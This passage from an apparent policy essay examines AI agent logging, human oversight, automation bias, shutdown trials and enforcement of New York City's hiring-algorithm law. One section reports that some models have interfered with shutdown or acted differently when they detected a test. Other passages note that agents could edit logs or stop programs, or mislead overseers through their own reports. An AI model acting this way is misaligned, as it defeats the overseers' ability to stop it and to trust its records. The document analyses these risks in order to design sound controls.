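The draft groups the triggers for logging into three categories. The first is ordinary operation, such as a software error, an unusual input or a user's request. The second is automated monitoring, such as when a program detects that the model's performance has drifted or that its inputs fall outside the domain it was built for. The third is human oversight, so the log can record when a person intervened as well as what the system did.

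A log entry can include a timestamp, an identifier for its source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity rating. The draft's clause on traceability only recommends timestamps, using the word "should". However, the VDE outline of a later clause lists them among the information that logs must capture, so the draft may still require them. Timestamps matter a great deal for agents that run several processes at once. In the migration, an investigator would want to know whether a batch was deleted before or after its copy was checked, and could not tell from two entries without timestamps.

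Providers must also document and justify their criteria for relevant events, and specify how the system reacts to failures, including a full log memory. The reaction to a full log matters because an agent could stop working, overwrite its oldest entries or carry on without a record. Carrying on without a record is the most convenient option for the customer, but it makes an accident hardest to investigate.

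The logging component can be inside or outside the AI system. An agent with administrator rights might be able to alter a log on its own server, just as it might edit a stop program there. The draft requires organisations to identify what protection the logs need against tampering and disclosure, and has a clause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies. For agents with wide permissions, a separate log that they can add to but not edit would be safer.

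ISO/IEC say in their introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that logging adds cost and can slow the system down. A complete list of events fixed in advance is therefore unlikely to work, so a standard also has to regulate how those events are chosen.

#### The European layer: prEN 18229-1

DIN and other national bodies circulated the draft for comment. Its public preview contains the text of the definitions and general principles, the start of a table of traceability levels, and the headings for the classes of events.

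This draft defines an event as a change in a state or set of circumstances, such as a change in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, computing resource use, security status or data quality. A note adds that an expected change that fails to happen is also an event. This is useful because it covers the retailer's missing addresses. But software can record an absence only if someone has defined what should happen, so the provider would have had to specify beforehand that every copied order needs an address.

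The draft repeats the three purposes from Article 12 as requirements for the system's logging capabilities, and adds the special rules for remote biometric identification as a fourth. It explains that traceability under Article 12 means an authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the automatic logs. The account is sufficient if it lets them verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

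This is a narrower aim than explaining the system's behaviour. A log could show that a hospital's triage assistant was running the approved version, on the right kind of patient, and still not show why it ranked one patient below another. Even the narrower aim requires a lot of data for an agent, because an agent's behaviour depends on the model version, its instructions and the tools it is permitted to use. A provider that records only the model's name could not show that the agent was the product it had assessed.

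The level of traceability depends on the potential harm. Providers must answer a table of questions about each hazardous situation they have identified, and their answers determine additional requirements. The first question is whether any associated harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed to its cause.

Suppose a triage assistant wrongly sends home a patient with a slow-growing tumour, and a doctor discovers the tumour three years later. The AI Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have no logs left to investigate, whereas the draft's rule would have required it to keep them. The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows how long a harm takes to appear. Keeping logs longer also means holding medical data longer, and the draft has a clause on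 protecting logs and privacy.

"Harm" here means injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only when it can lead to one of those. The retailer's loss of addresses would probably not qualify, even if it cost the company millions. A welfare agency's loss of records might, because people could lose benefits they are entitled to.

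The draft sorts the events to log into classes according to their purpose:

- events that help people analyse hazardous situations, including those that can show whether the system presents a risk in the legal sense
- events that indicate a possible substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's assessed purpose
- events for the provider's post-market monitoring
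- events that help the deployer monitor the system in operation

Remote biometric identification has additional rules. The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, which fits the ISO/IEC view that a provider will discover some of these events only after release.

One event can belong to several classes. If a customer connects the triage assistant to a new source of patient data, the change might create a hazard, count as a substantial modification and explain a later drop in accuracy. Sorting events by purpose means a provider can't omit this one merely because no accident followed.

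### Three ways to arrange human oversight

Someone has to use the evidence that a log preserves. DIN's published contents list for prEN 18229-3 gives three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring.

In retrospective review, a person examines what the system has already done. A bank could have staff check a sample of each day's loan decisions and reopen the bad ones. This works when the bank can still correct a mistake the next morning. It is a poor choice for an agent that sends payments abroad, because those can be hard to reverse.

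With alert-triggered intervention, software checks for specified conditions and alerts a person when one occurs. One employee can then supervise far more activity than they could watch directly, but the software has to detect the problem. With continuous monitoring, a person watches the system as it works, like a safety driver in a self-driving car. This catches problems that no alert was designed for, but it requires the person's full attention, which fades when nothing happens for hours.

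A provider can combine the categories, but the log has to suit whichever it chooses. Retrospective review needs complete records that a person can search the next day, while an alert needs software that processes events within seconds. The ISO/IEC logging draft likewise distinguishes uses that require real-time access from uses that tolerate delay.

The draft's section on risk management has separate headings on "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict" and "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". By including them, CEN and CENELEC concede that a person may have too little time to intervene, have too much to watch, or be unable to intervene in real time at all. This concession is significant because the standard is written for Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a system while it is in use.

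*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises as naive Article 14's assumptions that overseers can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that somebody can technically halt or reverse its actions. The infeasibility clause suggests that the European committee accepts at least part of this criticism. The final clause would be valuable if it required another safeguard whenever people are too slow, but it would give fast systems an easy exemption if it only asked the provider to document the problem.

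#### Ninety seconds of an agent's work

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a second and begins to do something wrong. An alert reaches a person after 30 seconds. The person needs 60 more to open the dashboard, understand the problem and press stop. If *r* is the number of actions per second, *d* the delay before the alert arrives and *h* the time the person takes, the agent completes

*r* × (*d* + *h*) = 20 × (30 + 60) = 1,800 actions

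before it halts. The calculation assumes that the person is at their desk and that the stop works instantly. A 30-minute lunch break would add another 36,000 actions.

Training the person to react faster has a limited effect. If they halve their reaction time to 30 seconds, the agent still completes 1,200 actions. Even if they reacted instantly, the agent would complete 600 actions, because the alert takes 30 seconds.

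A designer can also work backwards from the number of wrong actions the company could tolerate. If that number is 100, detecting, alerting, deciding and stopping must together take no more than five seconds, and few people can understand an unfamiliar problem that quickly. The company could instead keep the 90-second reaction time and slow the agent to about one action a second, but it would then lose most of the speed that made the agent attractive.

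Designers therefore have more reason to use automatic stops when agents act quickly. Suppose the monitoring program detects the problem within two seconds and spends the other 28 confirming it and notifying someone. If the program could pause the agent as soon as it detected the problem, the agent would complete only 40 actions. The person would still need a minute to work out what had happened, but the agent would be paused during that time. However, every false alarm would also stop the agent for a minute, delaying 1,200 legitimate actions.

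Limits set in advance work even when the monitoring program misses the problem. A limit could restrict the agent to one deletion a second while letting it read files at full speed. The agent could then delete at most 90 records in the same 90 seconds. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) says that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override. For an agent, software outside the model would have to enforce the limit.

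Requiring a person's approval is also a limit, and it works well for rare and irreversible actions but not as a general rule. A reviewer who takes 60 seconds over each decision can approve 480 actions in an eight-hour shift, and the agent would take that many actions in 24 seconds. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. The paper favors having software select the actions that need a decision, which works only if the selection is well calibrated.

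The reviewer can also be overloaded. At 20 actions a second, the agent takes 72,000 an hour. If one action in a thousand triggers an alert, the reviewer receives 72 alerts an hour but can handle only 60. After five hours, 60 alerts are waiting, and the newest will wait an hour for attention. The reviewer may be tempted to spend less time on each one.

An automatic stop alone does not satisfy Article 14, which concerns oversight by natural persons. But a person can set the limits before the agent starts, decide whether it may resume after a pause, and review the record later. With an agent this fast, human judgement is probably most useful at those points. CEN and CENELEC's companion draft on risk management includes a hierarchy of risk control. In product safety, such hierarchies normally rank removing a hazard through design above relying on someone to react to it.

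### People who trust the system too much

More time will not help people who look at a wrong output and believe it. The AI Act calls this tendency to over-rely on a system's output "automation bias" and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some of these policies let agencies use an algorithm in important decisions only if a person reviews the result. Green concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect.

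In his view, the policies can therefore do harm because they create a "false sense of security" that helps an agency justify using a faulty algorithm. When the algorithm produces an unjust decision, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who failed to correct it, even if no official could have been expected to.

Green's argument is about people who assess individual predictions, such as a judge with a defendant's risk score. Someone overseeing an agent instead has to assess a long series of actions or a finished piece of work. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the problem also occurs with agents.

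Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a visible failure that made the automated checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others had that evidence but misread it.

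The researchers also interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. Several said they checked less as the system kept succeeding, and one scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another pointed out that a long exchange with an agent could be as mindless as a short one if the person's replies amounted to "yes", "no" and "fix this". A log full of human approvals is therefore weak evidence of oversight, because it shows only that somebody clicked, and perhaps when.

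The experiment gives some support for alerts, because a visible failure prompted people to look closely. But the silent defects passed the automated checks, so a monitoring program based on the same checks would not have raised an alert. Alert-triggered oversight directs people's attention to failures that software can already recognise and may leave them less watchful for others.

Better displays may not solve this either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A provider that evaluated the interface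 only by speed and user confidence would therefore have overestimated its benefit.

The programming exercises and question-answering tasks in these studies differ from work on a hospital ward, and several of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they checked important work more carefully. A trained overseer who is responsible for patients may well do better. But the participants who missed defects generally believed they were being careful, so professional pride is a weak safeguard.

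#### Awareness and testing

prEN 18229-3 has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Of the two, awareness is the weaker remedy. One of the interviewees knew perfectly well that he or she accepted output without evaluating it, and called this "more of a discipline problem". It is also hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that proving automation bias in a real oversight system is difficult, partly because for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased outcome would have been. Its authors want harmonised standards to refer to the latest research on the subject.

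Testers who don't know the right answers in real cases can use cases in which they planted the errors themselves. Spain's AESIA lists "forced error" among its awareness measures, and airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into luggage scans. Suppose a provider gives overseers 1,000 loan recommendations, 100 of them wrong on purpose, and the overseers catch 60 of the errors. This 60% detection rate alone doesn't measure automation bias, because some of the errors may be hard to spot. If a comparable group who never saw the system's recommendations decides 85 of the same 100 cases correctly, the gap of 25 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of how much the recommendations misled people.

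A standard could specify most of a planted-error test, including how many errors to plant, how to choose them and what comparison to make. The pass mark is more contentious. A miss rate of 40% might be tolerable for film recommendations but not for cancer scans, so a single figure would not suit all high-risk systems. The committee could instead require each provider to set a figure based on its own risk assessment and publish it. The test also covers only the kinds of mistake the tester thought of, and staff who know they are being tested will pay closer attention than usual.

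Even a good result in the provider's tests may not hold once the deployer is using the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* observes that the Act's division of responsibility between provider and deployer does not match the causes of the bias. The provider designs the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each person handles and what happens to someone who keeps overruling the system. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing series from the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends that organisations give overseers healthy, fair working conditions and enough time for review. The Act already requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A provider can test at its recommended workload and state that limit in its instructions, but repeating the test at the deployer's real workload would be more convincing.

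Green would go further and shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could proceed only after public review and democratic approval. Tests for automation bias could supply some of the evidence, but whether to use the algorithm at all would remain a political decision, which a standards committee has no authority to make.

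## Whether compliance with these standards can be checked

A provider can test its own overseers and stop button, but its customers and regulators usually see only the paperwork. The second premise of the argument for legal pressure is that these outsiders can tell whether a control works or is only described well. Whether they can do this depends largely on what the standard requires.

### Procedures, parts and results

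A standard can set requirements for how a company works, what its system contains, or what happens when somebody uses the control. The table gives an example of each kind of requirement for a stop function.

| Kind of requirement | Example | What an inspector examines | How a company could pass with a bad stop control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The company has a shutdown procedure and trains staff to follow it | Documents, training records, interviews | The procedure relies on a command that no longer works |
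| Design | The agent has a stop function that reaches all its processes | Code, diagrams, the button itself | The function exists but freezes when the server is busy |
| Performance | The agent halts within 30 seconds in a stated share of trials | Results of trials | The company ran only easy trials |

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, sets process requirements covering organisational context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and continual improvement, according to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026). A company could meet all of these requirements and still sell an agent that nobody can stop, so customers can't treat the certificate as a guarantee of the product. Certification is still useful because an update can break a working stop control, and a well-managed company is more likely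 to notice.

TS 8200 deals mainly with design, such as the control points through which a controller can act. ISO/IEC come closer to performance when they say that effective control must have acceptable side effects, use the correct span of control and work "as intended". But the company decides what it intended, so a stop that takes 59 minutes meets the last condition if the company intended its agent to halt within an hour.

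The European drafts differ in the kind of requirement they set. The quality management draft, prEN 18286, concerns process. The human oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, sets a design requirement that four kinds of intervention be possible. Its clause on testing for automation bias could become a performance requirement if the committee added a measure and a threshold. The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, is already fairly close to a performance requirement. An inspector could try to reconstruct from a system's logs how it was functioning on a particular day, and fail the provider if the logs were inadequate.

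### Verification and validation under TS 8200

Clause 9 of TS 8200 covers the verification and validation of controllability. In engineering, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. Specifications are incomplete, so a system can pass verification and still fail validation. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* points out that people's idea of what software should do is informal, and that engineers can capture it only "as far as possible".

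Suppose the specification requires the retailer's migration agent and its three child processes to end within 30 seconds of a stop command. A verification test would time them. If all four end in 20 seconds, the stop control passes, even if most customers can no longer find their orders on the website. Validation should catch this problem, because the retailer needed a stop that left the shop usable.

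The verification part of the clause covers functional and non-functional testing. A functional test would send the stop command and check that the system reaches the intended state. Non-functional tests usually measure qualities such as speed, reliability and behaviour under heavy load. The validation part includes retrospective validation, which in other industries means judging a process already in operation from its records. For an agent, those records would include the logs of earlier stops. Two annexes contain examples of the documentation, but they are informative, so companies need not follow them.

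ISO/IEC recommend, but do not require, that developers verify and validate an AI system's transitions to its target states during testing. *Overview of testing AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025) offers some guidance on how to test, by mapping general testing processes to the verification and validation stages of the system's life cycle.

In TS 8200, ISO/IEC accept that a system may always have states its designers missed, because nobody can fully determine a deep learning model's possible outputs in advance. They also warn that the first part of a transition can be too brief to record. An inspector checking whether an agent took one last action after the stop command may therefore need more detailed logs than the company normally keeps.

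The most important remark for shutdown is that when a transition fails, the system can return to its original state and then either try again or stay there. This is sensible for most operations, but a failed stop can return the agent to the state in which it was deleting records. The tester therefore has to find out what happens after a first stop command fails.

ISO/IEC (2024) costs 159 Swiss francs, which is trivial for a regulator but a nuisance for a member of the public who wants to check a company's claim.

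### Checklists and experiments

Compliance is harder to test when the control includes a person. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests as ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act.

An auditor can use a checklist of items derived from the article. The paper's examples include whether the overseer has a stop button and whether somebody has told the overseer about automation bias. Checklists are cheap and familiar, but a company could satisfy every item and still have overseers who catch nothing. It is also unclear how specific the items should be, how often auditors should repeat the check, and when a list is complete. An auditor could, for example, add items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

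An empirical test measures whether oversight works. Overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether the overseers noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and corrected decisions accurately. Such a test is expensive and requires people trained in fields such as psychology, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. A result from one hospital may not apply to another. Nobody has settled whether a company should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

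Some requirements are difficult to check by either method. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so testers have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the company is allowed to justify it afterwards. Uncertainty about the rules may also discourage small businesses from using AI at all, because they often can't afford a compliance department.

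The paper suggests combining the methods, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. A company can truthfully report that its agent has a stop button even if the button halts one copy of the agent and leaves three running. Auditors would catch more of these cases if they also tested some systems at random, regardless of their checklist results.

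Shutdown is one of the easier parts of Article 14 to test. Experts can usually agree on whether a process is still running 30 seconds after a stop command, but they may disagree about whether an overseer properly understands a system's limitations.

### A specimen requirement

A performance requirement for the shutdown of an agent might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. An authorised person, or an authorised monitoring program, shall be able to trigger the stop with a single action whenever the agent is running.
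2. The stop shall apply to every copy of the agent that the deployer is running, every process those copies have launched, and every credential they hold.
3. No new action shall start later than one second after the trigger. Within 30 seconds, all the processes shall have ended and the system shall be in a safe state that the provider has listed in its documentation. Nothing shall restart without a manual reset.
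4. A log that the agent cannot alter shall record the time of the trigger, the end of each process and the final state.
5. The provider shall run 300 trials before release, and again after any change to the model, the stop program or the agent's permissions. The trials shall cover the operating conditions listed in the documentation. The system passes if every trial meets items 2 to 4. The provider shall report all trials, including those from any series that it abandoned.
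6. The deployer shall hold an unannounced drill on the live system every three months, using the staff on duty.

An inspector can check most of this without judging the company's culture or the model's intelligence. The list of safe states is the weakest item because the provider writes it. A lazy provider could list "all processes ended" as a safe state and ignore the condition of the customer's database. The inspector would have to review the list with someone who knows the customer's business.

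The trials need not be expensive. If each takes five minutes, including resetting the system, a computer can run all 300 unattended in 25 hours. The quarterly drill costs more per attempt because it interrupts real work, but it also tests whether night-shift staff can find the shutdown button.

### What 300 successful stops prove

Let *p* be the probability that the stop fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

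(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A stop that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 trials without a failure, and one that fails more often has a lower chance. Passing all 300 trials therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

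Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often people use the control. At that rate, a company that stops one agent a month would expect a failure about every eight years, while a company that stops 1,000 a month would expect ten failures a month.

The test will also reject some good systems. A stop control that fails only once in 1,000 uses has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. The committee could allow one failure, but the provider would then need 473 trials to support the same 1% limit.

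The provider could abuse the test by repeating it until the system passes. If the true failure rate were 1%, a provider that ran 20 series of 300 trials would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one series with no failures. If it published only that one, the report would be accurate but very misleading. Item 5 of the specimen therefore requires the provider to report abandoned series.

It is easy to overlook whether test trials are independent. Stopping the same idle agent 300 times in a row provides little more evidence than stopping it once. If the stop control freezes only when the database is busy, none of those trials will reveal the fault. Dividing the 300 trials evenly among six operating conditions would help, but 50 trials without a failure in one condition show only that the failure rate there is likely below about 6%. Four successful quarterly drills support only a failure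 rate below about 53%, so drills are useful for exposing problems with people and live systems rather than for estimating the failure rate.

The result also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. *Regulating AI Agents* gives an example that concerns ordinary performance, not shutdown. Anthropic had an agent run a vending machine in its own offices, and the agent did much better after the company improved the models and oversight tools. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Similarly, a stop control that works in the provider's laboratory could fail on a customer's network.

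### When the model may not cooperate

In experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down or behaved differently when they detected a test. Either behaviour undermines a certificate that relies on the model's cooperation.

Suppose the stop control is an instruction that the model reads and is supposed to obey. If the model obeys in all 300 trials but can distinguish trials from real use, the results are little evidence of what it will do in real use. Running 3,000 trials would only give a more precise estimate of how often it obeys in trials.

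ISO/IEC TS 8200 says that developers can achieve control through facilities built for the purpose, or through ordinary functions that were not designed for control but can provide it. Typing "stop" into an agent's chat window would be using an ordinary function in this way, but a certificate should not depend on it.

The usual response is to put the stop outside the model, in the separate controlling system that TS 8200 describes. Trials then mostly measure the stop program, the server and the network, which cannot detect that they are being tested. A tester could make the result independent of the model's behaviour by replacing the model with a dummy program that ignores every request to exit, then checking that the stop still ends it.

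An external stop program can also be small enough to check with more rigorous methods, such as formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. IEC 61508 and two other safety standards related to ISO/IEC's draft *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025) recommend formal verification for safety-critical software. Proving that a short stop program always sends a kill command is far easier than proving how a large language model will respond to a request.

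An external stop still depends partly on the model. If the agent has permission to change the stop program, or to start processes that the program can't reach, the stop works only if the agent cooperates. The inspector therefore has to check the agent's permissions as well as the timing of the stop. Someone must also notice a reason to use the stop. The evidence may come partly from the agent's own reports, and if these persuade everyone that nothing is wrong, nobody will stop the agent.

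Certificates can also go out of date. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that occasional inspections are poorly suited to agents that adapt as they work. The specimen's rule on repeating the trials covers only the provider's deliberate changes, so it would miss an unplanned change in the agent's behaviour.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

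Even a good test doesn't help if the inspector doesn't know which systems the rule covers. New York City had this problem with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and regulates software that employers use to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex, publish the results, and notify applicants that they use the tool.

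*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early attempt to measure compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators acted as job applicants and searched for the required documents from 391 employers. The employers were randomly sampled from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

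Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and only 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report, which is only a slightly higher rate.

The data cannot show that 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether any of these applies. Two companies could use identical software, and only one might need an audit because it gave the score more weight than any other factor.

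An employer without a published audit might therefore be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might also have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Another employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool did not need an audit.

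#### The audits that employers published

The published results looked suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and US practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

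The employers had a reason to withhold bad results. Publishing a low ratio does not violate Local Law 144, which sets no minimum, but an applicant could use the ratio as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The fine for failing to publish is at most $1,500 per violation per day, so a lawyer might well advise an employer that not publishing would cost less than risking a lawsuit.

Readers also had trouble judging the quality of the published audits. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules did not specify how auditors should access the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Employers could exclude some historical data as long as they disclosed the exclusion.

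#### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law over its first two years. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same material and found at least 17 potential problems, though this doesn't mean that 17 of the companies broke the law, because the figure counts problems rather than companies.

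The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached it. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. (Their firm sells advice on these audits, and DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers, so both have some interest in making stricter enforcement sound likely.)

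The sources disagree about whether the law let the department investigate proactively. *Null Compliance* says it did not, whereas the comptroller found that it did and that the department rarely used this power. The department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It probably had little chance of seeing such evidence, because a missing audit did not prove non-compliance and most test complaints were misrouted. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to develop a way of finding violations without complaints.

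The law did have some effect. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

#### Making missing compliance visible

A shutdown law could easily repeat the mistake by requiring test reports only for agents "capable of serious harm" and letting each company decide which of its agents met that description. If a company published no report, outsiders could not tell whether it had skipped the tests or concluded that none of its agents qualified.

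A legislature could instead define the law's scope by facts that are easier to establish, such as whether an agent can send payments or delete customers' records. It could require any company claiming an exemption to register the agent and give its reasons. It could also put all test reports in one public register, which New York's law did not do. If a registered agent then had neither a report nor an exemption, the violation would be obvious. Companies could still fail to register agents, so the regulator would need the power to look for unregistered ones.

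The reports could be false. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found fabricated data from both regulated companies and the outside auditors they hired. Inspectors could guard against this by running some of the shutdown trials themselves, with little warning, on the system that customers use. Each of these trials would interrupt customers' work, so the law would probably have to limit how often inspectors could run them.

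## What companies adopt without being required to

With or without regulation, a company that runs an AI agent nearly always wants to be able to turn it off. The third premise of the argument for legal pressure, that companies adopt too little when left alone, is therefore unlikely to hold for every control. It is more plausible for measures such as staffing a night shift to watch the agent, or holding back a profitable product until its stop control has passed 300 trials.

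### The case for voluntary practice

People who favour voluntary practice argue first that companies adopt controls out of self-interest. The retailer whose agent copied 6 million orders without their addresses bore much of the damage itself, so it would want a better stop button even without a law. Developers have a similar motive because they use their own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on what it had learned.

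Customers and insurers can also push companies to adopt shutdown controls. A bank that lets an agent move money will want to know how to stop it, and can write the method into the contract. An insurer that covers damage done by an agent can charge more if nobody has tested the agent's stop control. A company whose control is slightly better than a rival's can also get better prices, whereas a law usually treats all companies that comply the same.

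Engineers may also learn faster than rule-makers. An ISO/IEC project can take 36 months, but an engineer can repair a shutdown program on the afternoon it fails. Companies can then spread the lesson without a regulator. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the American chemical industry, reports that scholars expect members of a trade association to copy one another's best practices, embarrass those that lag, and gradually come to see good conduct as normal.

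A rule written too early can also preserve a method that engineers would otherwise abandon. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but future models may be harder to inspect. If a law required every developer to monitor written reasoning, and models later reasoned in a form that people couldn't read, companies would still have to pay for a check that revealed little. A performance requirement would avoid much of this problem, but good performance is harder to define for monitoring than for shutdown.

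### The case against

Self-interest gives a company reason to prevent only the harm it suffers itself. Suppose a travel agency's AI agent crashes a small hotel's website by sending it too many requests. The hotel loses a day's bookings, while the travel agency loses almost nothing and may never find out. The agency therefore has good reason to monitor the agent for leaks of its own data, but very little reason to monitor it for harm to the hotel.

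A lawsuit could move the loss back to the travel agency, but the hotel would first have to work out whose agent it was, which may be difficult. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that six presented themselves to websites much as a person's Chrome browser would. Only seven published stable identifying details that a website could check.

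Buyers also struggle to judge the quality of a control. They can see a stop button in a sales demonstration, but not whether it ends every process the agent has started. If they can't tell a good control from a bad one, they won't pay extra for the good one, and the supplier that ran 300 trials has higher costs than the one that ran none. Economists call this a market for lemons, after bad used cars. King and Lenox warn that an industry code can make the problem worse by creating a "smoke screen" behind which all members look alike.

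Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competitive pressure can lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. Every developer might prefer that they all spend another month on testing, but a developer that does so alone may lose customers. The paper treats this as a collective action problem, which companies are more likely to solve if they trust one another and lose little when a rival doesn't cooperate.

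An industry agreement could supply some of that trust, but it is hard to enforce. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. Competition law also often restricts the penalties that an association can impose on its members.

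### Which controls serve their owner

These arguments apply to some controls much more than to others.

| Control | Who gains most | Main cost to the company | Likely without a law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic off switch | The company running the system | A little engineering | Yes |
| Stop that ends in a safe state | That company and its customers | Designing and testing the sequence | Often, if the mess would be its own |
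| Logs for fixing faults | The company's engineers | Storage | Yes |
| Logs kept for years | People with a claim against the company | Storage, and evidence for their lawyers | Less likely |
| Close monitoring | Partly the company, partly outsiders | Staff and computing | In part |
| Stopping a service in use | Often outsiders | Refunds and angry customers | Reluctantly |
| Later release after more testing | Often outsiders | Lost sales | Only sometimes |

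"Logging" can be too broad a category because companies have more reason to keep some logs than others. Engineers want a record of last week's errors because it helps them repair the system. A record kept for three years may help an injured patient prove a claim, so a company's lawyers might prefer not to keep it.

A developer that has a shutdown control may still be unwilling to use it. Suppose a developer serves thousands of businesses with one model, and a monitor raises an alarm. Halting inference for an hour would cost the developer $1 million. There is a one in 20 chance that the alarm is real and that the model, if left running, would do $40 million of damage to people who aren't customers. The halt would therefore prevent $2 million of damage on average, which is more than it costs. But if the developer expects lawsuits to make it pay for only a tenth of the damage, the halt would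 save it $200,000 on average, so it has a financial reason to keep the model running.

The numbers are invented, and a developer that fears for its reputation might halt anyway. Still, the example shows how a company with an excellent stop control could be slow to use it, a problem that no test of the control would reveal.

### What the makers of agents disclose

The AI Agent Index is the best survey of current practice. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 publicly available agents that could do general tasks with little supervision and were either widely used or made by a major company. Twelve were chat applications, five were browser agents and 13 were platforms for automating office work. The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public sources, as of 31 December 2025, and gave the companies four weeks to correct them. Companies made substantive comments on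 only four agents.

| What the researchers found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented stop, although the agent runs autonomously | 4 |
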